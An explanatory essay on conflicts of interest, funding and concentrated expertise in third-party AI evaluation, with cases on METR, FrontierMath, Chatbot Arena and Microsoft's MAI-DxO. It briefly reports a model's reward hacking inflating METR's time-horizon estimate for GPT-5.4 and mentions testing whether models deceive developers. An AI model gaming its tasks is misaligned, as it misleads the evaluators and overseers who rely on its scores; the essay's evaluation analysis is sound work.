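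During METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks in its notes on the process but still answered "No" to the checklist question about simultaneous employment, so a reader who looked only at the checklist would have missed the most important conflict in the report. Bak-Coleman also found that a former OpenAI employee had worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and that the report's checklist did not show this.

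Another weak point is that AEF-1 does not expressly bar a developer's rival from controlling the evaluator, though it does bar the developer. Anthropic invested in OpenAI's assessor Goodfire in 2025. There is no sign that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake that Anthropic still holds. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. Members with ties to a company whose product competes with one under discussion can contribute, but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

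Bak-Coleman's examples show ties, but not that any of them changed a finding. The gaps are still real. The forum could close some by adding questions about the past four years and about job offers, but no checklist can deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back.

The AI Evaluator Forum has since asked for more in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories. It says that evaluators inside companies should have full editorial control, do no other significant business with the developer, and refuse any payment that depends on their findings. METR's October review would fall short of this standard because the client could veto the report. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic would probably fall short too.

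### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid can change what they report comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). The state required many factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

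The trial covered 473 factories over two years. About half of them kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers made several changes at once:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent engineers visited a random sample of the factories soon afterwards and measured the pollution again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

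The repeat measurements showed that 59% of factories broke the legal limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, but auditors under the old system had reported 7%. A suspicious number of those auditors' readings fell just under the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a standard. The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report.

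Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so a few dishonest firms can't explain the old system's failures.

The trial made several changes together, so their effects can't be fully separated. Random assignment and central payment removed auditors' reason to please a factory, while repeat measurements made lying riskier. Similar reforms may help AI evaluation less, because a judgement about whether a model would deceive its developers is harder to check than a chimney reading, which engineers can repeat with a second probe. Leading AI evaluators also depend more on their public reputations than a local pollution auditor does. The trial shows that auditors can be badly biased when the companies they audit choose and pay them, but it doesn't measure how biased AI evaluators are.

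### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies are a more familiar comparison, but the evidence from them is weaker. Banks paid these agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

Nobody assigned the agencies to banks at random, however, so the effect of payment is hard to separate from other causes. The agencies' models underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide, and many investors with their own money at risk made the same mistake.

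An older episode isolates the effect of payment better than the crash does, although it was not a randomised trial. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, found that Moody's gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's to the same bonds. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

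### FrontierMath

A developer can also pay for the test itself. In November 2024, Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The original paper did not mention that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on it. No earlier model had passed 2%. Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to the paper the same day.

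Some of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know about OpenAI's role, which caused an outcry in January 2025. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised and said the contract had stopped Epoch from disclosing the arrangement until around the time of o3's launch. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see all the questions and solutions except the solutions to a set of 50, which Epoch held back. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on this material.

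The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This doesn't show that OpenAI had cheated in December, although it looked bad for the company. The public model differed from the one OpenAI had tested, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and the two organisations had used different selections of problems.

Epoch handled the next stage better. It launched Tier 4, a harder set, in July 2025 and disclosed OpenAI's funding and access from the start. OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, while Epoch held back the other 20, which allowed a simple check for contamination. In early 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI could see (18%) and 10 of the 20 it could not (50%). If the model had learned the solutions in training, it should have done better on the problems OpenAI could see.

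In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The best score at the tier's launch was about 5%. A score of 97.6% would fit one failure in 41 or 42 problems. If Epoch had still never given OpenAI the solutions to about 20 of them, the model failed at most one of those, and OpenAI's access to the other solutions can't explain a success rate of at least 95% on that group.

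The score is therefore strong evidence, despite OpenAI's funding, that GPT-6 Astra can solve nearly all of these problems. A smaller doubt is that each test sends the questions to the developer's servers, so a company could in theory save them and work out the answers before its next model. A reader can ask for the separate score on the held-back problems, who ran the test, and how often OpenAI's models had already seen the questions. Theorems that nobody had proved before don't raise this doubt, because there was no solution to leak.

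### The leaderboard dispute

Chatbot Arena, a popular public leaderboard, shows people answers from two unnamed models, asks which they prefer, and turns the votes into a rating for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues analysed about two million of these comparisons. They found that a few large companies had tested many unreleased models on the site and could choose which results to make public. Meta privately tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

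Even if all 27 versions were equally good, their ratings would differ by chance, and the highest would typically be about two standard errors above the true value. With a standard error of 6 points, the top-rated version would look about 12 points better than it was.

LMArena, which runs the site, replied that its policy on private testing was public and that any developer could test models privately. It disputed several of the paper's figures, including the share of open models on the site. It also argued that any lucky advantage fades because it rates a model on new votes after release, and that publishing scores for models the public can't use would be pointless.

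The reply about new votes is right as far as luck goes, but the 27 versions probably also differed in how well they pleased voters. A company that picks the most popular of 27 gets a higher rating that lasts, even if the model is no better at anything else. A rival that can afford to test only two versions is less likely to find such a model, so private testing may favour large companies even if it is open to everyone.

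Meta then promoted Llama 4 with the second-place rating of an "experimental" version that it had tuned for conversation. The publicly downloadable version later ranked 32nd. LMArena said Meta had not followed its policy as intended, and changed the rules. Both sides of the wider dispute had a stake in it. Several of the paper's researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, while LMArena needs the large developers to take part. Readers can still rely on the central fact that companies tested many versions privately, because LMArena defended the practice rather than denying it.

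### Does a disclosed tie matter?

Evaluators with ties to developers can fairly object that critics often stop investigating once they find a tie. A tie does not make a finding false. OpenAI funded the test behind GPT-6 Astra's mathematics score, but the score still stands. People who have worked at a developer may know best where to look for problems, so excluding everyone with a connection could leave evaluations to people who understand the systems less well.

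A tie does affect how much weight a finding deserves, and the effect depends on what the evaluator found. Suppose an independent evaluator calls 90% of safe models safe, but also 20% of unsafe ones. An evaluator who wants to please the developer calls 95% of safe models safe, and 50% of unsafe ones. For a newcomer who starts at even odds:

| Finding | Independent evaluator | Evaluator with a conflict |
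|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | 82% likely to be safe | 66% likely to be safe |
| "Unsafe" | 89% likely to be unsafe | 91% likely to be unsafe |

These rates are invented, but the pattern holds whenever a conflict of interest makes an evaluator reluctant to criticise. Good news from that evaluator is weaker evidence than usual, and bad news is at least as strong. In a real case, METR said Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold, even though Anthropic had redaction rights and METR relies on it for access. That is a good reason to take the warning seriously, but it is weaker evidence about METR's independence in general, because readers can't see any criticism that METR decided not to make.

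Disclosure may also help readers less than they expect. In an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20, or about $24 if they had to disclose this incentive. The guessers discounted the advice, but too little. Professional evaluators have reputations to protect, so they may behave better than the advisers. The experiment still suggests that a policymaker gains little from reading a disclosure if they then take the finding at face value.

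### Other ways to pay

Changing who pays can reduce one bias and introduce another:

| Source of money | Who would choose the evaluator | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | Leniency, to win repeat work |
| A pool of developers' money | The fund or a public body | Rules and budgets that suit the industry |
| Philanthropy | Donors choose whom to support, and developers choose whom to admit | Donors' beliefs and investments |
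| Government | A public agency | Political priorities and national interests |

A pooled fund stops an evaluator from depending on one client. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, and that the Frontier Model Forum convene its founding members to provide the first money. The forum would be a quick way to start, but it represents the companies under evaluation, and voluntary contributors can leave. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on Meta's platforms, also relies on voluntary contributions. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, so it can't take that money back after an unwelcome ruling, but the board still needs Meta to keep adding money.

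Kalkar and colleagues would require developers to pay for evaluations but not let them choose the evaluator. A fund administrator would collect fees from companies, assign a qualified evaluator to each job, and pay the evaluator as agreed stages were completed. A company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict, but couldn't pick a replacement. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block. Of the proposals, this is the closest to the Gujarat system. One difference is that Gujarat could pay for accuracy because the engineers could measure it, whereas Kalkar and colleagues would not pay evaluators more for finding more failures, since that would bias them towards reporting failures.

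Even compulsory fees leave the industry some influence. American drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992. Congress has to renew the system every five years, after the agency and the industry negotiate its terms, including targets for how fast the agency works. Although no company can choose its reviewer, the industry can use these negotiations to press for faster reviews.

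Philanthropy has paid for much of the independent work so far. It lets a group such as METR refuse developers' money, although Tech Policy Press calls it unpredictable and too small for the job. Donors can also have interests of their own. Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment round in Anthropic, supports AI safety groups through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) objects to ties of this kind across the AI Evaluator Forum's members. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing, had raised $7.5 million by its launch, according to The Decoder. Its donors included the AI Underwriting Company, which is behind the AIUC-1 certificate and could gain if audits become more common, as well as employees of leading AI companies.

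These interests can bias findings in different directions. A donor with shares in a developer may benefit from reassuring findings, while a donor who fears an AI catastrophe may prefer to fund people who expect to find danger. A reader can learn from a list of donors that bias is possible, but often can't tell its direction.

Governments can pay evaluators without asking the industry for money, and some can compel companies to cooperate. But they also want investment and want their own country's companies to succeed. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones. The finding may well have been right, but the center belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI. A reader could reasonably give more weight to the same finding from an institute in a country with no leading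 developer.

Assignment by a third party has the best evidence, because it was part of the reform that worked in Gujarat, and it could be combined with any of these sources of money. But it needs enough competent evaluators. If only two or three groups can test a model for a particular danger, and all of them hope for future work with the same developers, assigning them at random won't change much.

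## Whether evaluation expertise is concentrated in too few hands

More money won't quickly produce people who know how to test the strongest models, because much of that skill comes from practice with systems that few people can use. An article in Fortune (2026), which supports the FRONTIER AI Act, says most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models. It also says technical talent isn't what is missing, and points to outside groups such as METR. But those groups are small, and the people best able to check one evaluator's work may be its former colleagues or rivals for the same access.

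### What insiders know

An evaluator may try dozens of prompts, tools and budgets before finding a set-up that gets a model to show a skill. The published report usually describes the set-up that worked. If the failed attempts aren't published, the next team may repeat them and wrongly conclude that a model lacks the skill. A newcomer comparing two scores can't tell whether the lower one comes from a weaker model or a less experienced evaluator.

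When a test set is private, outsiders can't see its ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys. Evaluators sometimes need to keep the test set secret even from the company being tested. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods do too little to protect either side's secrets, especially the evaluator's.

Confidentiality agreements can cover problems with the testing as well as facts about the model. If an evaluator discovers that a developer's software lowers the score by cutting off long answers, the agreement may prevent the evaluator from warning anyone else. A newcomer also won't hear about an evaluation that the two sides abandoned, so can't ask why it ended.

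Evaluators with early access to a model may have weeks of practice before anyone else can start. Other people's findings arrive after the company has decided to release the model. Adan and colleagues found no record that any of their twelve African projects had used a model before its release or examined the internals of a proprietary one. Evaluators without early access can't tell how a model behaved before the company added its final safeguards, or whether an early tester's warning changed anything.

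People also carry knowledge between organisations. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation group Guidelight. Hedley has also been a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, directed the AI programme at the charity Longview Philanthropy and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser at Transluce. Readers who see METR and Transluce agree probably won't know about that connection.

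Bak-Coleman used AI to help draw his map of these links and doesn't claim it is complete. The map can't show whether such links are more common here than in other specialised fields, and a shared colleague doesn't make a finding wrong. But these ties are harder to spot than a payment. Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 is too lenient about ties between friends and colleagues.

Reputation is probably the hardest thing for an outsider to learn about. In a small field, insiders can ask a friend which teams read their transcripts carefully and which rush. A newcomer sees only a list of well-known names, which may show little more than who the companies have invited before.

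### Agreeing on what to worry about

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, says outside assessment could bring a wider range of perspectives, approaches and expertise than a company's own review. That benefit depends on choosing outsiders who think differently from the company's staff. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that the group's paper also warns of capture, where overseers come to serve the industry they oversee. The paper notes that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk, a focus that may leave out harms to civil rights and liberties. The group's companion piece, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most.

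Evaluators can share blind spots without any dishonesty. A developer's safety team and its outside evaluators might all sincerely worry about cyberattacks, yet never think to test whether the model gives worse legal advice to a tenant who writes poor English. Kalkar and colleagues fear ideological capture as well as capture by industry, and add that developers largely decide what gets assessed.

People who change jobs can also bring knowledge out of companies. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote both of the Center's papers, studied bias in Facebook's advertising, then led responsible AI strategy at its parent company, Meta, and now directs the Center's AI Governance Lab. She probably knows which questions a company would find hard to answer.

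For an earlier study, *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who worked in AI auditing, model evaluation, standards or training. Most thought the work required technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but they disagreed about how much of each a practitioner needs and how to apply it. Some wanted technical standards to make the work more consistent, while others had found that standards restricted what they could examine. They also disagreed about who should accredit or certify evaluators.

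Without an agreed description of competence, clients will probably rely on names they already know. The study doesn't test this, and its 15 interviews can't show how widespread any opinion is. The study also isn't fully independent of the Center's two papers, since Bogen worked on all three.

### Designing a test and running it

Adan and colleagues offer a way to find out who is really in charge of an evaluation. Their framework, PAAI, stands for power, access, adequacy and independence. They divide power into two parts. Design authority is the right to decide what counts as harm, which tasks to use and how to score them. Infrastructure authority is control of the computing, data, funding and access to models. An evaluator can have either without the other, which gives four arrangements:

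| | Evaluator controls the infrastructure | Others control the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator leads the design** | Constrained independence (SAfriSenti) | Dependent innovation (AfroBench) |
| **Others lead the design** | Execution without design (EU AI Office) | Extractive collaboration (Kenya's AI Safety Institute) |

The rest of the framework covers the terms on which the evaluator can use these resources, whether the test is rigorous and suits local conditions, and whether the evaluator could publish and continue without anyone's approval. Even the most independent evaluators in the table are "constrained", because they can still run out of money or volunteers.

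Adan and colleagues chose their African cases by searching for projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 sources, examined 47 in detail and kept 12 projects. Three researchers categorised each project separately, then discussed their differences until they agreed. They classified four projects as extractive collaboration, five as dependent innovation and three as constrained independence.

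Uhura, for example, is a benchmark from Masakhane, an African research community. The team translated two English tests into six African languages and published the results independently. But it accessed the OpenAI and Anthropic models through the companies' online services, used free credits from OpenAI, and included several OpenAI employees as co-authors. Adan and colleagues rate its independence as partial because the companies could have ended that access.

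Only two projects had a high rating. One was SAfriSenti, in which South African universities collected more than 115,000 tweets in five languages to test how well models recognise sentiment. They used their own computers and some paid cloud services, with no outside funding. The other, by Sunbird AI in Uganda, needed about 20 hours on powerful processors, paid for by a foundation grant. For modest tests like these, having control of the resources mattered more than having a lot of them.

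A Spanish study of fetal ultrasound used scans from hospitals in five African countries. It ran on one ordinary graphics card, but the team in Spain designed the study and did the analysis.

Adan and colleagues admit that the link between infrastructure and independence holds partly by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. With so few cases, the pattern is mainly useful as a reminder to ask who could have stopped the work.

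### Kenya's part in the joint tests

Adan and colleagues then applied their questions to three joint exercises that the international network of government AI institutes held in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Only four of the ten participating institutes are recorded as running any tests in February, and six of nine in July.

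Kenya's institute is the network's only African member. In February it marked the models' Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis for that language. Singapore had already run the tests for all ten languages on its own platform and written the marking guide.

Kenya did more in July, when the exercise covered AI agents. It built ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools they required. France was the only other country outside the leadership whose institute contributed new tasks. Singapore still ran Kenya's tasks and supplied the scoring rules, and the public record doesn't show that Kenya could run them again on a later model. Kenyan staff are co-authors of both reports, so the author lists alone don't show how the institutes divided the work.

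National wealth doesn't fully explain the division, since Canada also has no record of running a model in any of the exercises. It did translate questions and analyse answers in Cantonese and Farsi.

In July the automated judges disagreed with human reviewers 15% to 41% of the time, depending on the judge, and did worst on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India wasn't a member, and Kenya had no control over the scoring. Adan and colleagues point out that the people best placed to notice the errors had the least authority over the tools, but don't claim that this caused the errors. The February results are a reason for caution about drawing that conclusion, because disagreement was then highest for Japanese, at 18.9%, although Japan was one of the leaders.

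All these findings come from documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's. The report on the first exercise identifies only its three leaders, so seven of the study's 29 records are blank. A missing record doesn't prove that an institute did nothing, and documents can't show whether Kenya or Canada wanted to run models. Adan and colleagues plan to hold interviews, which might answer that. The joint tests also don't fully confirm the African findings, because two of the twelve African cases are Kenya's roles in those tests.

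### The case for a small circle

Much of this concentration has an innocent explanation. Fathom notes that the field is growing but still young. Nobody in 2026 could have had ten years' experience of testing AI agents, and the first people to learn were bound to work at the developers or a few specialist groups.

Some of their knowledge should also stay secret, such as private test questions and ways around a model's safeguards. Secrecy is harder to defend for ordinary lessons, such as how a larger budget changed a score or why a harness marked correct answers wrong. Evaluators could safely publish far more of these lessons.

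Specialists also find things that other people miss. METR's reviewers roughly halved the estimated time horizon of GPT-5.4 after they recognised reward hacking. A competent statistician who had never read an agent's transcripts might have missed this and correctly calculated the margin of error for a wrong estimate. The Frontier Model Forum argues that outside specialists can design tests in areas where a developer lacks expertise, and that using a different method can show whether a safety conclusion holds up.

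But a model has many kinds of users, and no one group of specialists understands them all. In one of the twelve African projects, a team led from Kenya used public documents to critique HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark. The team objected that the benchmark neglected tropical diseases and relied on Western clinical assumptions, problems that an expert in AI agents might never have noticed. It proposed an alternative but ran no models, so it did not measure how much these problems changed any score.

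### Five evaluators with one blind spot

Concentrated expertise matters most when several evaluators agree that a model is safe. If they learned the same methods from one another, they may all overlook the same danger.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a dangerous skill lies in a blind spot that every evaluator shares. If it doesn't, each evaluator still has a 20% chance of missing it, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* evaluators miss the skill is then:

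m = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2ⁿ

For one evaluator this is 28%. Now suppose a newcomer starts at even odds that the model has the skill, and that evaluators never raise a false alarm. After *n* clean reports, the remaining chance of danger is m ÷ (1 + m). The table compares this with evaluators who also miss 28% each, but whose mistakes are unrelated:

| Clean reports | Chance of danger if mistakes are unrelated | Chance of danger with a shared blind spot |
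|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 22% |
| 2 | 7% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 9% |
| 20 | Almost zero | 9% |

A second opinion helps in both cases. Further reports from the same circle add very little, and even a thousand couldn't bring the figure below 9%. One evaluator with a different method could help more than all of those reports. The percentages are invented, and nobody has measured how often real evaluators share a blind spot, so a newcomer can't calculate how much to discount reports from the same circle. They can still ask whether the evaluators used the same tasks, harness or evidence from the developer.

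A long list of supporters needs similar treatment. Brundage and colleagues' proposal for deep audits has 48 authors from at least 28 organisations. The list shows wide support for the idea, but the authors developed their case together, so their agreement doesn't amount to 48 separate confirmations.

A blind spot shared by evaluators does less to undermine a finding that a model is dangerous than a finding that it is safe. If one evaluator shows that a model can break into a network, and the success was genuine, it doesn't matter that the other evaluators learned from the same teacher. Disagreement within a close group also deserves attention, because its members have fewer differences in method that could explain it. In its open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to embed several organisations with differing viewpoints and let them explain where their conclusions differ. This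 would help readers more than a joint statement that played down the differences, though a company could still choose several evaluators with similar views.

### Spreading the knowledge

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has put some specialist practice into writing. Its July 2026 guidance for third-party evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gives step-by-step advice on elicitation. It advises evaluators to use two to five questions for early experiments, another 70–80% of the questions for adjusting the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. If evaluators publish records of the settings they rejected, other teams can avoid the same failures.

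On a benchmark with 100 questions, these percentages would leave 20 to 30 questions for the final score. If a model answered half of them correctly, its score would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. According to a footnote, the percentages are a rule of thumb and the number of questions matters more. An experienced evaluator would already know this, but a beginner might not.

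The guidance also recommends checking some early results against the developer's scores or other published ones, because a model can perform badly if a provider has set it up incorrectly. This is a good way to find faults, but it makes later agreement less informative. An evaluator who looks for faults only when the scores differ will tend to end up with a score near the developer's. A report would be more useful if it gave the score before any correction.

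The guidance doesn't cover the interpretation of results or most agent tests. It also leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of whether AI helps people carry out a task. Governments rely on such work to judge danger. A new evaluator could use the guidance to run a sound question-and-answer test, but would need someone else's help to decide what the score means for public safety.

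Free software lowers another barrier. Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, and Moonshot, from Singapore, come with many public benchmarks and keep detailed logs. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, describes a similar Microsoft tool, PyRIT, which helps people probe AI systems for weaknesses. If everyone adopts one tool, a bug in it can affect everyone's results. But outsiders can check open code, as Batzner and colleagues did when they worked out why one of Stanford's official scores was zero.

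Training programmes can teach people to use these tools, and Groves and colleagues want governments to include such skills in national education plans. Graduates will still need models and computing power to practise with. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has enough computing power. They propose that each institute in a joint test should lead at least one part, run models itself and be free to publish separately. They also want funding that lasts several years, because all twelve African projects depended on temporary resources.

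More governments now have institutes that could take part. According to CEPA, a think tank, Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have set up their own since the network began. These institutes will add independent sources of evidence only if they run some tests of their own.

Researchers can test public models without the company's invitation, but a serious attempt to break a safeguard looks much like misuse, so the company may close the researcher's account or threaten legal action. At the 2024 workshop that Stanford HAI summarised, participants called for legal and technical "safe harbours". A legal safe harbour protects researchers from lawsuits if they act in good faith and follow agreed rules, such as reporting a dangerous flaw privately first. A technical one protects their accounts from suspension.

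American law gives evaluators only partial protection. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts, and a test for racial bias may not count as security research. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a copyright exemption for research of this kind, partly because it thought the main obstacle was the companies' control of their own platforms. The Great American AI Act would shield only licensed evaluators from most lawsuits.

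A safe harbour would let people test public models and publish what they found without first winning a developer's trust. People without that trust are also the least likely to share the insiders' blind spots. A graduate student still wouldn't be able to see unreleased models or company records, and companies would still need a way to tell researchers from attackers, perhaps by having universities vouch for the researchers.

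## How to check a claim and an evaluator, worked on three real cases

Few newcomers will test a model themselves, even with a safe harbour to protect them, but they can still learn a lot about somebody else's test. The easiest checks should come first, because a claim that fails one needs no further checking.

| Time needed | What to check | Where to look | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
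| Minutes | The exact claim | Summary of the original report | A headline that goes further than the result |
| Minutes | Who ran the test and who paid | Author list, funding statement, note on independence | Mistaking a company's own test for outside confirmation |
| Minutes | Whether the source is first-hand | Links in the news story | Counting copies of one result as separate evidence |
| An hour | Method and exclusions | Methods section, appendices, footnotes | Comparing scores from different models, tasks or rules |
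| An hour | Comparison group | Description of the people or rival systems | An unfair contest |
| An hour | Uncertainty | Sample size, number of runs, error margins | A lead that chance could easily produce |
| An hour | Other parties' results | Leaderboards, reanalyses, critics | A result that only one group can get |
| Expert help | Raw outputs | Transcripts and logs | Undeserved passes, including reward hacking |
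| Expert help | Task quality | Sample questions and answer keys | Broken or irrelevant tasks |
| Expert help | Elicitation | Settings, budgets, failed attempts | A weak effort that hides what a model can do |

How much checking a claim needs depends on the decision. An editor who only wants to report that Microsoft made the claim can stop after a few minutes, but a hospital that may buy the system needs to check further. A reader can also reasonably stop when no likely answer to the next question would change the conclusion.

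Nobody has tested this list on journalists or policymakers, and the nearest evidence comes from schools. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022), Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues studied 499 high-school students, some of whom had six lessons in leaving an unfamiliar website to see what others say about it, as professional fact-checkers do. Those students became better at judging whether online material was credible than students in similar classes without the lessons. This result is encouraging for the quick checks but is weak evidence about the harder ones, because a website's backers are easier to identify than a fault in a harness.

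### Microsoft's 83%

In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* reported that the diagnostic system MAI-DxO had correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of very hard medical cases. General physicians with reference materials got 36% right. The journal *Science* published the study the same day.

A journalist can quickly find out who ran the evaluation. An earlier version of the paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), has 15 authors, who all worked at Microsoft AI and include its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman. Microsoft built the system, the test and the software that marked the answers. Other specialists reviewed the paper before *Science* published it, but they didn't run the test again. The news stories that followed in English, Korean and Chinese reported the same result, so they aren't further evidence for it.

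The announcement's title goes beyond what a diagnosis score can support. Some of the press was more careful than the company. Revell's (2026) Fox Business headline, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, makes clear who is making the claim and what kinds of doctors and cases were involved.

Each case in the simulation comes from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or the AI then asks questions and orders tests, and a language model with the full case file replies. If the published case has no result for a test, the language model invents a plausible one, because a reply of "not available" would reveal that the doctor or the AI was on the wrong track. Another language model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts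 as correct.

The AI's advantage over doctors depends heavily on whether the doctors could look things up. Park (2026), in *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a doctor"), a report for the Korean site iNews24, puts doctors' accuracy at 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and internet search. The 2025 version gave only one figure for doctors, 20%, which made the AI look four times as accurate. Doctors can normally look things up, so 36% is the fairer comparison, and it makes the AI about 2.3 times as accurate.

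Even 36% may understate what a hospital would achieve. Park cites TechCrunch's objection that the doctors were internists and general practitioners, whereas hospitals usually give cases this difficult to specialists or teams. A dermatologist, a neurologist and an infectious-disease specialist working together might do much better than one generalist, but the study doesn't measure the difference.

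Chance is a smaller worry. Nori and colleagues kept the 56 newest of their 304 cases for a final test. With 56 cases, a score of 83% would have a margin of error of about 10 points, and a score of 36% would have a margin of about 13. The doctors' margin would be wider if only a few took part, because some doctors are better than others, but a 47-point gap is still far too large to be luck.

Contamination is worth asking Microsoft's press office about. Many of the 56 newest cases were published after developers had finished collecting training data for 2025 models, so the answers probably weren't in that data, but they might be in a newer model's. Microsoft could remove most of the doubt by reporting the 2026 score on only the cases published after the underlying model's training data ended.

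A journalist should also ask how much of the 83% is due to Microsoft's work rather than the underlying language model. MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one language model play five doctors, including one who argues with the rest and one who watches the cost. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) retells the case of a patient who kept falling, bruised easily and had bleeding gums. GPT-5's answer on its own focused on nerve damage and missed the cause. MAI-DxO's answer took into account that the patient had had a gastric bypass and ate little fruit, and correctly gave scurvy as the likely cause.

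The averages in the 2025 version are less dramatic. OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6% by itself and 79.9% inside MAI-DxO. The main gain was a drop in the estimated cost of tests and visits, from $7,850 to $2,397 a case. With a budget close to $7,850 a case, the system reached 85.5%. It helped other models more, by 11 points on average. Much of the diagnostic skill therefore came from the underlying model, at least in 2025.

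An expert needs to check the language models that run the simulation. Microsoft asked physicians to review 508 of the replies to players' questions. They flagged eight, and agreed after discussion that none gave away the diagnosis. In-house physicians also marked 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the automatic marker on five, usually because it had been too strict. So few errors couldn't produce the gap, although an outside panel would have been more convincing than Microsoft's own doctors.

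The study shows much less about everyday practice. Every case in the journal ends with a diagnosis, so the main test can't measure how often the AI would frighten a healthy person or order a needless biopsy. Microsoft also used cases from American emergency admissions, which are closer to everyday medicine. The AI scored 80% on these and the doctors 47%, a narrower gap than on the journal cases. But EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation didn't establish what happens to patients. A study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston might do so. EconoTimes describes that study as planned and Park describes it as already under way; a call to the hospital should settle which is right.

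A newspaper could accurately write, "In a simulation that Microsoft designed and ran, its AI diagnosed 83% of very hard published cases, while generalist doctors with textbooks and internet search diagnosed 36%." That claim is credible, but it isn't evidence that patients would be better off. A trial comparing the health of patients whose doctors did and didn't use the system could provide that evidence. If a team of specialists scored 75% on the same cases, Microsoft's result would be much less impressive. Microsoft has said it will release the evaluation code to researchers, so an outside group could try to reproduce the score.

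### What a 27-hour time horizon means

Policymakers have probably seen METR's work as a steeply rising curve. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes engineers and businesspeople endlessly reposting it, often to suggest that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers. In the latest version, from November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

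Opening the original is especially worthwhile here, because each retelling can lose a qualification. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), for example, is a useful pointer, but it summarises an MIT Technology Review article that itself describes METR's report.

The 27 hours is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate. The most common mistake is to read it as how long an AI can work alone. According to METR, AI agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

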